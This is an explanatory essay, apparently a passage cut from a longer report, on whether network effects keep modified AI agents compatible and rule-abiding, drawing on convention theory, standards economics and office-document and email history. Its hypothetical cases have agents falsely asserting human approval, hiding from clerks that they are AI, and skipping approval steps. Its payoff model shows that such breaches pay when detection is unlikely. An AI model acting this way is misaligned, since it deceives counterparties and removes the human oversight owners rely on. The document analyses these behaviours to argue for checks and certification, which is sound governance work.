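# Do network effects keep modified AI agents on shared protocols and norms?

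## What is the claim about compatibility and modified agents?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as calling a tool, sending a message or placing an order. Anyone can download certain models, modify them, and connect the resulting agents to other people's agents. The need to connect seems to limit the modifications, because an agent that no other agent can understand is not much use for buying and selling. The claim is that this need for compatibility would keep modified agents on shared ways of communicating and, in a more ambitious version, on shared safety rules.

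A firm that makes office furniture might want an agent to buy its supplies. It downloads an open-weight model, which is a model whose weights the developer has published. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on several thousand old purchase orders, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. It also writes a scaffold, the code around the model that sends its messages, runs its tools and stores its memory. Then it connects the agent to the agents of forty suppliers. The firm now runs a modified agent, meaning one whose model or surrounding software someone has changed after the original developer released it.

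The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a February 2026 guide to agent standards, quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents, "models using tools in a loop", to show how simple they are to build. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts both the model and its scaffolding as parts of the agent, so a firm that rewrites only the scaffolding has still modified its agent.

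To trade, the firm's agent and the suppliers' agents need a protocol, a published set of rules for the form and order of messages between systems. Current examples include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) places them at different layers of one stack, so a firm might well use both. Such protocols govern what passes between systems and leave each system's internals to its owner. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026), which introduces another standard, presents it as an advantage that agents can share a common interface while still using their own models, frameworks and tools. A supplier who receives a well-formed order therefore learns almost nothing about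 how the firm trained the model that wrote it.

A protocol's existing users are its installed base, and a large installed base is a reason to join. Economists speak of a network effect when each user of a standard gains as more others use it. The effect is direct when the gain comes from the other users themselves. For a furniture maker, each new supplier on the protocol is one more firm to buy from. The effect is indirect when the gain comes through products that the users attract. Somebody writes an invoice checker for the protocol because thousands of firms might buy it, and the furniture maker benefits even if it never trades with any of them. Growth also makes leaving harder, as *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) notes of large platforms. A furniture maker that invented its own order format would give up both gains, and whether it would do so depends on what the private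 format is worth to it.

### Format, procedure and conduct

An agent and its partners can share a message format, a procedure and rules of conduct. The format for an order might have named fields for the item, quantity and delivery date. The procedure settles who confirms what, and when. For example, the supplier might confirm that the timber is in stock before the buyer commits, and an offer might lapse after a day of silence. Rules of conduct might require the agent to tell a human sales clerk that it is an AI, ask a manager to approve any order above a certain sum, and obey the rules on a supplier's website about automated access. Rules of conduct differ from formats and procedures because a party would benefit from breaking them.

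A message can be perfect in format and false in content. Suppose the protocol has a field in which the buyer's agent states that a human has approved the order. An agent that has learned to fill in the field without asking anyone will send orders that every supplier's software accepts. The format can require that a statement be there, but whether the statement is true is a question of conduct. Chan and colleagues see the same difficulty in letting users vouch for their own agents, since the other side may have no way to assess what they claim. (Sometimes it can check the work instead. A customer who cannot judge how reliable a programming agent is can still run tests on the code.)

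Procedure is harder to classify. For some steps, the parties care little about who takes them as long as someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped telephone call. Each party would prefer that the other pay to call back but would rather pay than not talk at all, and if both call, both get a busy signal. Deciding which agent sends the confirmation is a problem of this kind. Other steps are safeguards that put one side at a disadvantage. A buyer's agent that waits two hours for a manager's approval may lose a bargain, which creates an incentive to skip the wait. A procedure may therefore contain both harmless matters of order and conduct rules that look like them, and telling them apart requires looking at who gains from skipping a step.

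### Driving on the right and not littering

Philosophers drew the relevant distinction long before modified AI agents existed. In his 1969 book *Convention*, David Lewis asked what makes a practice such as driving on the right a convention, given that the people who follow it need never have agreed to it. He gave five conditions. In some recurring situation, everyone follows the practice, and everyone expects the others to follow it. They all rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way. Each person wants everyone to conform, provided that at most one person doesn't. Each would also have the same preference about some rival practice, such as driving on the left, if that were the established one. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

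In the simplest model, two friends want to dine together and have two restaurants to choose from. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't. Once both expect to meet at the first restaurant, a friend who goes to the second alone gets 0 instead of 1. Meeting at the first restaurant is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that anyone who departs from it alone does worse. Driving on the right is another example, because a driver who switches to the left alone risks hitting oncoming traffic.

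Littering has a different structure. *Using behavioural science to reduce littering* (Kolodko and Read, 2018) treats it as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by dropping a wrapper, since finding a bin is a nuisance and one wrapper hardly changes the street, yet everyone ends up worse off if they all do it. A walker who learns that nobody else litters is still tempted to do so, unlike a driver, who has every reason to keep right once everybody else does.

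Ullmann-Margalit built a theory on this contrast in *The Emergence of Norms*, a book of the late 1970s. It treats norms as possible solutions to the problems posed by certain types of situation, including coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. (The third type is inequality, where a norm protects whoever is better placed.) Sunstein (2016), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book, finds the coordination cases much simpler because the parties' interests more or less coincide. For prisoner's dilemmas, the review quotes Ullmann-Margalit's requirement of "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions", which becomes more pressing as the group gets larger and less determinate. An open network is about as large and indeterminate as a group can be, because any firm may join with an agent that nobody has dealt with before.

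Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, asks whether following a rule runs against self-interest. A trader on a stock exchange floor signals with her fingers how many shares she wants. If she makes up her own signals, nobody punishes her, but she fails to trade. Following a social norm, by contrast, often means giving something up. People do so because they expect that enough others follow the norm, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may penalize them if they don't.

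Those expectations can change the payoffs of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* shows this with Bicchieri's version, which ranks four outcomes from best to worst. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player gets the best outcome by cheating a partner who cooperates. Where a norm of cooperation is in force, the same cheating brings only the third-best outcome and mutual cooperation brings the best, so each player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. This is the most promising way a conduct rule might come to sustain itself as a convention does. But the new payoffs apply only to players who have the expectations and care about them, and an owner who fine-tunes an agent to pay as little as possible may be training that concern out of it.

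In practice the boundary is blurred, as Bicchieri admits. The trader with odd signals hurts only herself, but a reckless driver hurts other people, who blame him, so traffic rules become social norms as well as conventions. Littering also depends on what others do more than the dilemma alone would suggest. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) studied it in natural settings in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separating what most people do from what most people approve of. By Kolodko and Read's account of this work, the great majority of people did not litter where there were no more than two pieces on the ground, and the number who littered more than doubled once there were three. Wide observance can therefore support a conduct rule, but in this case it did so because people take cues from one another, not because littering made anyone incompatible with anything.

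Repetition also helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden argues that cooperation can itself become a convention when the same parties meet repeatedly and each cooperates as long as the other does. His example is two academics who swap houses every summer and must decide whether to leave the place tidy. The furniture maker and its regular timber supplier are in much the same position, unlike a buyer making a single purchase from a stranger.

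### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim about modified agents is really two claims, and they need different evidence.

The weak claim is that modified agents will keep using the common message format if they stand to gain from dealing with other agents, because they would lose partners by abandoning it.

The strong claim is that, for the same reason, modified agents will also follow the common safety rules, such as disclosing that they are AI systems, asking for approval and obeying the rules of the sites they use.

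The weak claim treats a format as a convention in Lewis's sense, and it seems plausible. If the furniture maker's agent gives the quantity field the wrong name, forty suppliers' systems are likely to reject the order, and the firm will find out within the hour. The strong claim holds only if safety rules work like field names, so that whoever breaks one loses their partners. This is far from obvious, because an agent that hides from a sales clerk that it is an AI still gets its order through, possibly at a better price.

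A lasting group of modified agents would refute the weak claim if it could gain by dealing with outsiders but still abandoned the common format for one that outsiders cannot read. A bug that garbles messages for an afternoon would not refute it, and neither would a private shorthand that a firm's agents use among themselves, as long as they return to the common format with suppliers. Most owners who fine-tune a model will probably never touch the code that formats its messages, so their agents will stay compatible out of inertia. That is consistent with the weak claim but does not support it. Support would come from cases in which an owner had a good reason to change the format but held back for fear of losing partners.

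The strong claim is easier to refute. Modified agents that break a safety rule but still send valid messages and keep their partners would count against it. One such agent would refute the claim only if it allowed no exceptions, and it is fairer to read it as a claim about tendencies. The right test is then to alter a number of agents in the same way, connect half of them to a network where they have something to gain, and leave the rest unconnected. If the connected agents break the rule just as often as the others, compatibility isn't what keeps agents from breaking it. Good behaviour by connected agents would be weak evidence without this comparison, since the original developer's safety training may have survived the fine-tuning.

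### Who has argued something similar

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab says an agent requires only a language model, a small control loop and some simple tools. Many language models are available, including powerful open ones that run locally. The lab concludes that agents are a technique, like calculus, and so are hard to regulate the way one regulates a service such as Uber. Protocols supply agents with their tools, so they "might most shape agent behavior by making some agents easier to build than others". The precedent is the early internet, where no one could force builders to adopt the common standards, but anyone who wanted to communicate with others had to use them.

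The precedent matches the weak claim almost exactly. The further claim about behaviour depends instead on ease of building. If the easiest way to build a purchasing agent includes a request for human approval, many purchasing agents will include one, because their builders do not care enough to take it out. This influences indifferent builders but has little effect on an owner who wants the approval step gone and can delete it from the scaffold. The Lab acknowledges this limit. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, it lists markets, laws and social norms beside architecture as things that regulate what people do, and it counts protocols as just one aspect of architecture.

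Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing the whole question. They expect network effects to be crucial wherever two parties must share a protocol, but they also see how those effects can do harm. A dominant firm may profit from an identity system that does not recognise its competitors' agents. An insecure protocol may be hard to abandon once it is common, because anyone who leaves loses traffic and benefits only once enough others have left too. The pressure behind the weak claim can therefore preserve a bad standard as easily as a good one.

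They write that certifying the companies that develop or host agents could fail if many users modify and run their own. They suggest certifying the agents themselves, so that others can decline to deal with any that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without an encrypted HTTPS connection. Developers and users would then have a reason to keep the safeguards. This proposal adds what the strong claim is missing. A shared message format doesn't check agents or turn them away, so somebody has to be willing to do both.

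Other work on the same forces raises different concerns. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, call open protocols such as MCP a "rulebook" for healthy AI markets and are concerned about monopoly. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) warns that proprietary protocols could win too early and build their design limits into the world's infrastructure. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, by contrast, argues that AI agents will reduce lock-in to closed platforms. If this is right, the pressure that even the weak claim relies on may fade.

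Nobody appears to have tested the whole claim. The 2025 paper *When Machines Meet Each Other* covers a closely related subject, network effects in systems of several AI agents. A full test would need deliberately altered agents and a benefit from connection that the experimenter can raise or lower. It would also have to measure format and conduct separately, because the furniture maker's agent could send correctly formatted orders without ever asking the manager.

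## When do network effects hold users to one standard?

A network effect holds a user to a standard when the partners they would lose by leaving are worth more to them than what they would gain. Economists worked out most of the theory in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and video recorders in mind, but it carries over easily to message formats. The theory explains how a market settles on one standard and why users may stay with it after a better one appears.

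### How a market tips

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled rival firms whose customers must choose a product before they know how many others will buy it. The most a customer will pay depends on the product's value by itself and on how many users the customer expects it to have. Suppose a purchasing program is worth $100 to the furniture maker by itself, plus $2 for each supplier it can reach. The firm will pay up to $180 if it expects forty suppliers to join, but only $110 if it expects five.

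Katz and Shapiro then kept only the outcomes in which customers' expectations prove correct. If all the rival products work together, there is exactly one such outcome, and the firms have equal shares. If the products are incompatible, there may be more than one, and customers' expectations determine whether one firm supplies the whole market or several divide it. Customers will pay more for a firm's product if they expect the firm to dominate, which leads the firm to dominate.

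A market split evenly between two standards can be fragile. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this literature, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) imagine a crowd of identical users who care only about using the same standard as one another. While half use each standard, nobody has a reason to switch. But if a few people happen to switch, everyone who gets another chance to choose joins the larger side. This process, which economists call tipping, continues until the whole crowd uses one standard.

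Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of a famous 1989 article, showed how chance can decide which technology wins. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 6, the other half have the opposite tastes, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first, buyers follow their tastes, and because the two types arrive in random order, A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But once B leads by more than 40 adopters, that lead adds more than 4 to its relative value, so even buyers who prefer A choose B, and B's lead can only grow. With these numbers, one technology or the other gains a lead that large after about 1,700 buyers on average.

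In this state, called lock-in, a small subsidy to A would no longer change anyone's choice. An observer who knew everyone's tastes in advance could not have predicted which technology would win, and the winner may be the worse choice in the long run. In a later commentary, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page credits Arthur with showing that the prevailing view that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

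In Arthur's model, buyers benefit only from people who adopted before them. Farrell and Klemperer think this fits technologies that improve with experience better than most network effects, since a firm choosing a message format also cares who will join next year. Looking ahead can strengthen an early lead, because a small firm that expects everyone else to keep the old format must choose between using the new one alone and sharing the old one with the entire market.

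### Can an industry get stuck on a worse standard?

Losing touch with other users is a real loss, so economists speak of excess inertia only when users would be better off overall if they switched standards but don't.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of standardization can trap an industry in an old standard when its firms would prefer a new one. They found that this can't happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. If two firms would both gain from adopting a new format together, the first to choose knows that the second will follow, so both adopt it. But if information is incomplete, and neither firm knows how much the other likes the new format, each may be willing to follow but afraid to lead. Then both keep the old format, even though both would have preferred the new one.

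The reassuring half of this result is weak when there are many firms. The first of a thousand firms must predict what the second will predict about the third, and so on. Farrell and Klemperer consider such long chains of reasoning unreliable in practice. Complete information is also unlikely in an open network of agents, since their owners may be strangers with different aims.

Inertia can also arise when a change has to be gradual, because whoever moves first goes without partners for a while. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a comparison with penguins, which want to dive for fish but know that the first one in is the most exposed to predators. Newcomers may also move to a new standard too readily because they ignore the loss to the users they leave behind, an error known as excess momentum. An old standard has a weaker hold in a fast-growing market, where its existing users soon become a small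 part of the total.

The weak claim about modified agents depends on how strongly network effects hold users to a standard, not on whether the inertia is excessive. Economists disagree about how strong that hold is.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that users of a network benefit from one another but deny that markets usually fail as a result. Network owners can charge more once they have more users, so they have a reason to attract them with low prices. Users can also coordinate among themselves. Most telephone users make most of their calls to a few numbers, and a family can persuade the grandparents to buy a video recorder that plays the family's tapes. Companies that do a lot of business together can agree on compatible products. Liebowitz and Margolis trace many of the more pessimistic results to the assumption that a network keeps gaining from added size, however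 large it becomes.

The usual test case is the QWERTY keyboard. As Farrell and Klemperer recount, the economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became the standard through small historical accidents and has remained so although better layouts exist. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence against QWERTY is mixed and that any disadvantage may be only a few percent.

Farrell and Klemperer answer that even a small disadvantage shows how much users give up for compatibility. New typists still learn QWERTY, even though they have no old habits to unlearn. If they spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY makes them 5 percent less productive at it, they give up 1 percent of their earnings to use the same keyboard as everyone else, a surprisingly high price for a network effect that many people would consider weak. On ownership, Farrell and Klemperer reply that a network's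 owner often can't tell which users are worth subsidizing, and that charging every user the ideal price would usually leave the owner with a loss.

The dispute is hard to settle because, as Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a decisive natural experiment would have to give one standard an early lead at random in a market where the standards clearly differed in quality. The QWERTY argument gives some reason to think that users will put up with a mildly inferior format. But if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about telephone calls, network effects hold users less firmly when a few partners account for most of a network's value to a user, because the user and those partners can arrange to leave together.

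### Private benefit and coordination benefit

In *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, Simcoe and Watson (2019) ask why incompatible standards so often survive in markets with network effects. Their model has two players and two technologies, and each player prefers a different one. A player gets a private benefit, b, from using its preferred technology, whatever the other player does. This benefit might come from patents, existing products that work with the technology, or a head start in developing it. Each player also gets a coordination benefit, c, if both use the same technology.

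Suppose the furniture maker and a large timber supplier each have their own order format, with b = 2 and c = 5 for both. The maker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Supplier uses the maker's format | Supplier uses its own format |
|---|---|---|
| Maker uses its own format | 7, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Maker uses the supplier's format | 0, 0 | 5, 7 |

If both firms use the supplier's format, the maker gets 5. It would get only 2 by going back to its own format alone, so it stays. The same is true of the supplier if both use the maker's format. Both firms using the same format, whichever it is, is therefore a Nash equilibrium whenever c is larger than b. If b is larger, each firm uses its own format no matter what the other does.

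Reaching a common format is harder than staying on one. Simcoe and Watson call it fragmentation when everyone wants a common standard but they fail to agree on which. The model represents this as a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between keeping its own format and switching. Let q be the probability that the supplier keeps its own format. If the maker keeps its own, it gets 2 for certain and another 5 if the supplier switches, for an average of 2 + 5(1 − q). If the maker switches, it gets 5 only if the supplier keeps its format, for an average of 5q. The two averages are equal when q = 0.7. In general, q = (b + c)/2c, where b = 2 and c = 5 in this example. By symmetry, the maker keeps its own format with the same probability.

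The firms match only when exactly one of them gives way, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Both hold out 49% of the time, and both give way the other 9%, so that each adopts the other's format. Each firm can expect a payoff of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by giving way to a partner that was sure to hold out. So each firm would be better off if the two could settle on either format, even the one it likes less.

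Firms match less often as the private benefit, b, grows. With b = 4, each firm keeps its own format 90% of the time and they match only 18% of the time. With b close to zero, talking beforehand should be enough for them to match. The 42% is not a forecast for real firms. Farrell and Klemperer warn that mixed equilibria may be too pessimistic, because they make each side's choice as hard as possible for the other to guess.

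Forking arises when one side wants compatibility and the other opposes it. In the model, the opposing side has a negative c. That side is most likely to be a market leader, because compatibility would give its smaller rivals' customers access to its large network. Katz and Shapiro had already found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole.

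Suppose the timber supplier is such a leader, with c = −5, while the furniture maker still has c = 5 and both have b = 2. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the leader gains by switching when the formats match and the furniture maker gains by switching when they differ. Simcoe and Watson call this a contested fork and name the game "pesky little brother". In its mixed equilibrium, the formats match 58% of the time, mostly on the leader's format. If b is larger than the size of c for both players, each keeps its own technology and the fork is stable.

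A firm with a negative c, which prefers to be incompatible with its rivals, can look much like a firm that is strongly attached to its own technology. Simcoe and Watson suggest telling them apart by watching what the firm does when a rival becomes compatible with it. A firm that just likes its own technology has no reason to react, but a firm with a negative c will change its technology. For agent protocols, the greatest threat to compatibility may therefore come from the company with the most users rather than from the owners of modified agents.

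Splintering occurs when many separate choices leave an industry with too many standards. To model it, Simcoe and Watson add a third firm and assume that nobody gets c unless all three use the same format. With b = 2 and c = 5, three firms on three formats get 2 each. If they all adopted one firm's format, that firm would get 7 and the others 5. But a firm that switches alone gives up its 2 and gets nothing in return, so the firms stay on separate formats unless they coordinate a switch.

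### Four paths to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways to reach a common standard. One is a standards war, in which rivals compete for early users until the market tips toward one standard. It can be quick, but it often ends with one company controlling a closed platform, and cautious users may wait to buy until they know who has won. A war may also show that the network effects were weak. Bluetooth was conceived as a standard for home networking, but it lost that market to Wi-Fi and came to be used in headsets and keyboards instead.

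Another path is to negotiate, usually in a standard-setting organization. Negotiation can be slow because each side may hold out, hoping the others will give in first. Research that Farrell and Klemperer cite on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, found longer delays where participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake.

The parties may instead follow a leader, such as a large customer or the owner of a platform. A leader has some incentive to choose an efficient standard, but may have a stronger incentive to choose one that keeps competitors out.

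Finally, they can give up on a single standard and use converters, which translate between standards, or multi-homing, which means using several at once. Simcoe and Watson note that converters often work less well than a common standard and can prolong incompatibility by making it easier to live with. An AI model that reads one format and writes another would be a converter.

### A thousand agents

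The same reasoning applies to a large group, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1,000 agents use a common format, and each partner an agent can reach is worth 0.01 to it. With 999 partners, an agent gets 9.99 from the format. Its owner could design a private format that suits the agent better and is worth 2, perhaps because shorter messages save computing costs. Switching alone would mean losing 9.99 to gain 2, so the owner stays.

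But with the same numbers, agents that started with different formats would keep them. If each of the 1,000 has its own format, an agent that adopts a neighbour's gives up 2 to gain 0.01. Joining a format pays only if more than 200 other agents already use it. Network effects can thus protect a format that is already popular, but they can't make one popular in the first place. If enough agents left the common format for other reasons, the rest would do better to leave too.

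Some partners also matter more than others. Farrell and Klemperer call such network effects "localized" and give the example of instant messaging, where a user gains more when her friends join than when strangers do. Suppose a group of agents, perhaps all belonging to one company, do 90% of their business with one another. If they all move to a private format, each keeps that 90% and loses the other 10%. Each gives up about 1 to gain 2, so the group leaves.

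With these numbers, any group that does more than about 80% of its business internally benefits from leaving. Such a group could be quite small, but if all partners were equally valuable, more than 800 of the 1,000 agents would have to leave together to benefit.

The members have to leave together, because one that left alone would also lose its partners inside the group. A company that can update all its agents at once can do this easily. Independent owners would have to agree among themselves, though the family with the video recorder suggests that a small group can manage it.

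A group that left for good would be a counterexample to the weak claim, but it might not need to leave. If running two formats takes little extra work, the group can multi-home, using the private format internally and the common one with everybody else. It then gets most of the private benefit and keeps its outside partners. A good converter, by contrast, could lead a lone agent to leave the common format. If the converter preserved 90% of the value of the agent's connections, the agent would lose only about 1 by adopting a private format, so it would switch.

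### Adding a conduct rule

An agent that breaks a conduct rule doesn't automatically lose its partners, as it would if it abandoned the common format. Suppose an agent gains 1 by hiding from sales clerks that it is an AI. It loses its partners only if somebody finds out and the partners cut it off.

Let p be the probability that this happens and that the agent loses all its partners. The expected loss from breaking the rule is then 9.99p. A purely self-interested agent obeys only if this exceeds the 1 it would gain, so p must be greater than about 10%. In general, such an agent obeys only if the chance of exclusion times the value of the lost connections exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

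Network effects help because they increase what an agent loses if it is excluded. If each partner were worth 0.02 instead of 0.01, a 5% chance of exclusion would be enough to deter it. But if nobody checks, the chance of exclusion is zero, and so is the expected loss, however valuable the network is. The agent keeps its 9.99 and gains another 1, so compatibility gives it no additional reason to obey.

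The benefits of a network can also keep well-behaved users on it when some others behave badly. Spammers and telemarketers make a network less attractive to its other users, but Farrell and Klemperer observe that a few of them will not overturn the overall network effect.

Exclusion also has to be widespread. The agent loses only 0.01 when a single supplier refuses to deal with it, so even if every violation came to light, about 100 partners would have to refuse before the agent lost as much as it had gained. Those partners would need a way to share what they knew, and each would lose its own 0.01 by refusing. The group that does 90% of its business internally would be even harder to discipline. Even if outsiders caught every violation, they could take away only about 1 from each member, which is no more than the member gains by breaking the rule.

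## What kept documents, email and the internet compatible?

Office documents, email and the internet's basic protocols have stayed largely compatible for decades, although anyone could write incompatible software. The number of users contributed in each case, as did converters, dominant firms and governments, but their relative importance varied considerably. This section starts with documents because economists have estimated what buyers paid for compatibility.

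### The price of compatibility in spreadsheets

Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program for IBM personal computers, appeared in 1983 and soon became the standard for its market. Only some rival programs could exchange files with it, so comparing their prices shows roughly what that ability was worth. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets and an Empirical Test for Network Externalities* (Gandal, 1994) makes this comparison using 91 observations from the research firm Datapro's yearly reports for 1986 to 1991. Each observation gives one program's list price and features in one year.

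The method, hedonic regression, splits a product's price into the amounts buyers pay for each feature. Gandal used the logarithm of the price, so each feature multiplies the price instead of adding to it. In the preferred equation, Lotus file compatibility has a coefficient of 0.66. Since e^0.66 is about 1.93, a program that could exchange Lotus files cost about 93% more than an otherwise identical one that couldn't. The Lotus brand had a coefficient of 0.46, or about 58%, so buyers paid more for the ability to share Lotus files than for the Lotus name.

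Compatible programs also tended to be better. They were more likely to draw graphs, for example, and had room for larger worksheets. The regression controls for these features, but not for qualities that Datapro didn't record. Gandal therefore looked separately at programs from 1986 to 1988 that cost less than $200. The compatible ones averaged $151 and the incompatible ones $80, and the premium remained significant, though slightly smaller. Another weakness is the use of list prices, since shops gave discounts of 30 to 50%. But even if every compatible program had sold at 50% off and every incompatible one at only 30% off, which Gandal considers unrealistic, the premium would still have been about 38%.

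Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, fitted a similar model to data from 1987 to 1992. Spreadsheets that followed the Lotus menu tree, the arrangement of commands users step through to do tasks such as copying a column, cost 46% more on average. A 1% larger installed base was associated with a 0.75% higher price. These figures varied with the choice of products and the form of the equation, and vendors' pricing strategies may distort them, since a firm might charge less at first to attract users. *A hedonic study of network effects* found a similar effect for word processors.

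The two Lotus premiums measure different things. A shared file format lets users work with other people. Familiar menus mostly save users from relearning commands, though they also help an employer whose new staff already know them. The premiums can't simply be added, because programs that copied the menus often read the files as well.

Rivals responded to the demand. The share of spreadsheets in Gandal's sample that were compatible with Lotus rose from 42% in 1986 to 88% in 1989. From 1989 on, no incompatible program in the sample cost more than $60. Microsoft's Excel still overtook Lotus in the 1990s as buyers moved to Windows. Excel could open Lotus files, so the compatibility that buyers had paid so much extra for made it easy for them to leave the firm that had set the standard. A high price for compatibility in one year is therefore poor evidence that a format will still be in use ten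 years later.

### Word, OpenDocument and Office Open XML

Microsoft Word's formats have lasted much longer, partly because word-processor files are hard to convert well. Vignoli (2026), in *Why ODF is the only document format compatible with digital sovereignty*, describes a digital document as a set of instructions that a program follows to produce what appears on the screen. Another program may follow them differently, so that bullet points shift and tables lose their proportions. For many years the developers of rival programs had to work out much of Word's older .doc format from sample files. Conversion errors, such as renumbered clauses in a lawyer's contract, gave people a good reason to buy Word.

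The main challenge to Microsoft's formats came from the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which includes .odt text files. The standards consortium OASIS approved ODF in 2005, and it became an international standard the next year. Microsoft responded with Office Open XML (OOXML), which includes .docx and .xlsx, and made it the default in Office 2007. OOXML failed its first international vote but won approval in 2008, so there were then two international standards for office documents. Microsoft Office has been able to open and save ODF files since 2009. ODF users can therefore exchange files with the majority, who use Microsoft's formats, but they depend on conversion to do so.

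Several governments have tried to move that majority. An early attempt by Massachusetts failed. In July 2014 the UK government announced in a Government Digital Service post, *Making things open, making things better*, that it would save word-processor files as .odt instead of .doc. According to Linux Today's *U.K. Cabinet Office Adopts ODF as Exclusive Standard for Sharable Documents*, any software that government bodies bought in future had to comply with ODF.

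Four years later, *Open Document Format in government* (2018) reported mixed results. Over two years, the number of closed-format attachments that departments added to the government's website had fallen from about 8,000 a month to under 2,000. Open-format attachments had also fallen, from 4,000 a month to around 3,000, because departments were putting more of their material on ordinary web pages. But in the first quarter of 2018, people downloaded about 2.1 million Word and Excel files from the site, compared with 410,000 ODF text files and spreadsheets. Downloads don't reliably show what readers wanted, since many of the Word files were old and some may have had no ODF version. Still, the government had changed what its staff uploaded much faster than it changed the files in circulation.

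A reader asked why the government didn't convert its old files automatically. Terence Eden replied for the team that conversion always loses something and that an unchecked error could make an important document misleading. So the converters worked well enough for people to keep exchanging files, but the government couldn't rely on them to convert its archive unless someone checked each document.

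Germany has been less consistent. An early federal guideline recommended ODF, but a later edition downgraded it to "under observation", as the Föderales IT-Standardisierungsboard's *Unterlagen für die 8. Sitzung* (2025) notes. The board, which assesses IT standards for the federal and state governments, found that ODF met 17 of the 20 applicable criteria. It left three open because taking part in ODF's technical committee requires a membership costing $1,800 to $70,000 a year, the licence needed a lawyer's opinion, and nobody had settled what to do about all the government systems that generate or process office documents.

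Germany's states are to begin supporting ODF gradually from 1 January 2027, with an evaluation in 2028, according to Interoperable Europe's *German public administration sets 2027 target for nationwide ODF standardisation* (2026). When that report appeared in January, administrations still relied mainly on proprietary formats to exchange documents. The federal government's newer framework for digital infrastructure goes further and permits only ODF and PDF/UA, an accessible form of PDF, according to It's FOSS's *Big Win for Open Source as Germany Backs Open Document Format*. Agencies can formally comply well before they stop sending one another .docx files.

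Schleswig-Holstein shows how far a determined government can move away from Microsoft's office programs. By December 2025 nearly 80% of the state's workstations outside the tax administration used LibreOffice, a free office suite that saves in ODF by default, and the state put its licence savings at more than €15 million, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*. The remaining workstations still needed Microsoft's programs because certain specialist applications depend on Word or Excel, heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports. This is an indirect network effect, because software built to work with Microsoft's programs keeps offices using them. An office whose permit software produces its letters in Word, for example, has to keep Word.

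Denmark's digital ministry got less far. In June 2025 it gave 38 volunteers Collabora, a suite built on LibreOffice. TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026) reports that their Word templates had a missing font and random letters in bold, and that a few files from the finance ministry opened blank. One volunteer complained about having to fix styles. The pilot shows that users may lose formatting or content each time they convert a file, even when the new program is free. But a change of government ended the pilot before anyone evaluated it, so it doesn't prove that the old format won.

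The most telling case is the newer Euro-Office, an open-source office suite whose backers want Europe to depend less on American software. They control the code and have an obvious political reason to prefer ODF. Yet Vignoli's *Euro-Office and the default format* (2026) found that a November version of the desktop app creates new documents in Microsoft's formats and has no setting to change that default. Vignoli, who writes for the foundation behind the competing suite LibreOffice, calls the default a mistake. But he accepts the reasoning behind it, which is that people receive these files every day and won't adopt a suite that handles them badly.

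This is close to the evidence needed to support the weak claim about modified agents, but Euro-Office could have read and written Microsoft's formats while using ODF for new documents, as LibreOffice does. Vignoli suspects the default was a marketing decision, since Nextcloud, which offers the app, also offers a suite that concentrates on ODF. The need to exchange files explains why both suites support OOXML, but it doesn't fully explain Euro-Office's default.

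### SMTP, X.400 and the gateways

Email began as many separate systems. In the early 1980s, subscribers to a commercial service such as CompuServe or MCI Mail could generally write only to other subscribers, while universities ran several networks with their own mail systems. Two standards offered a way to connect these systems.

Jon Postel published the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) in 1982 for the research networks that grew into the internet. SMTP does very little. The sending computer names the sender and the recipients, the receiving computer accepts or refuses each recipient, and the sending computer then transmits the text. X.400, which the world's telephone administrations agreed on in 1984, also offered delivery receipts and could carry more than plain text, and a later version added security features. Its addresses had separate fields for the country, carrier, organization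 and person because its designers expected telephone companies to run much of the world's email.

X.400 had more features than SMTP and the backing of governments and large carriers, but SMTP had working software that cost almost nothing. The mail program Sendmail, which came with UC Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, could handle SMTP and several older kinds of mail. A university that connected to the internet therefore got email more or less automatically. SMTP addresses were also short enough to print on a business card.

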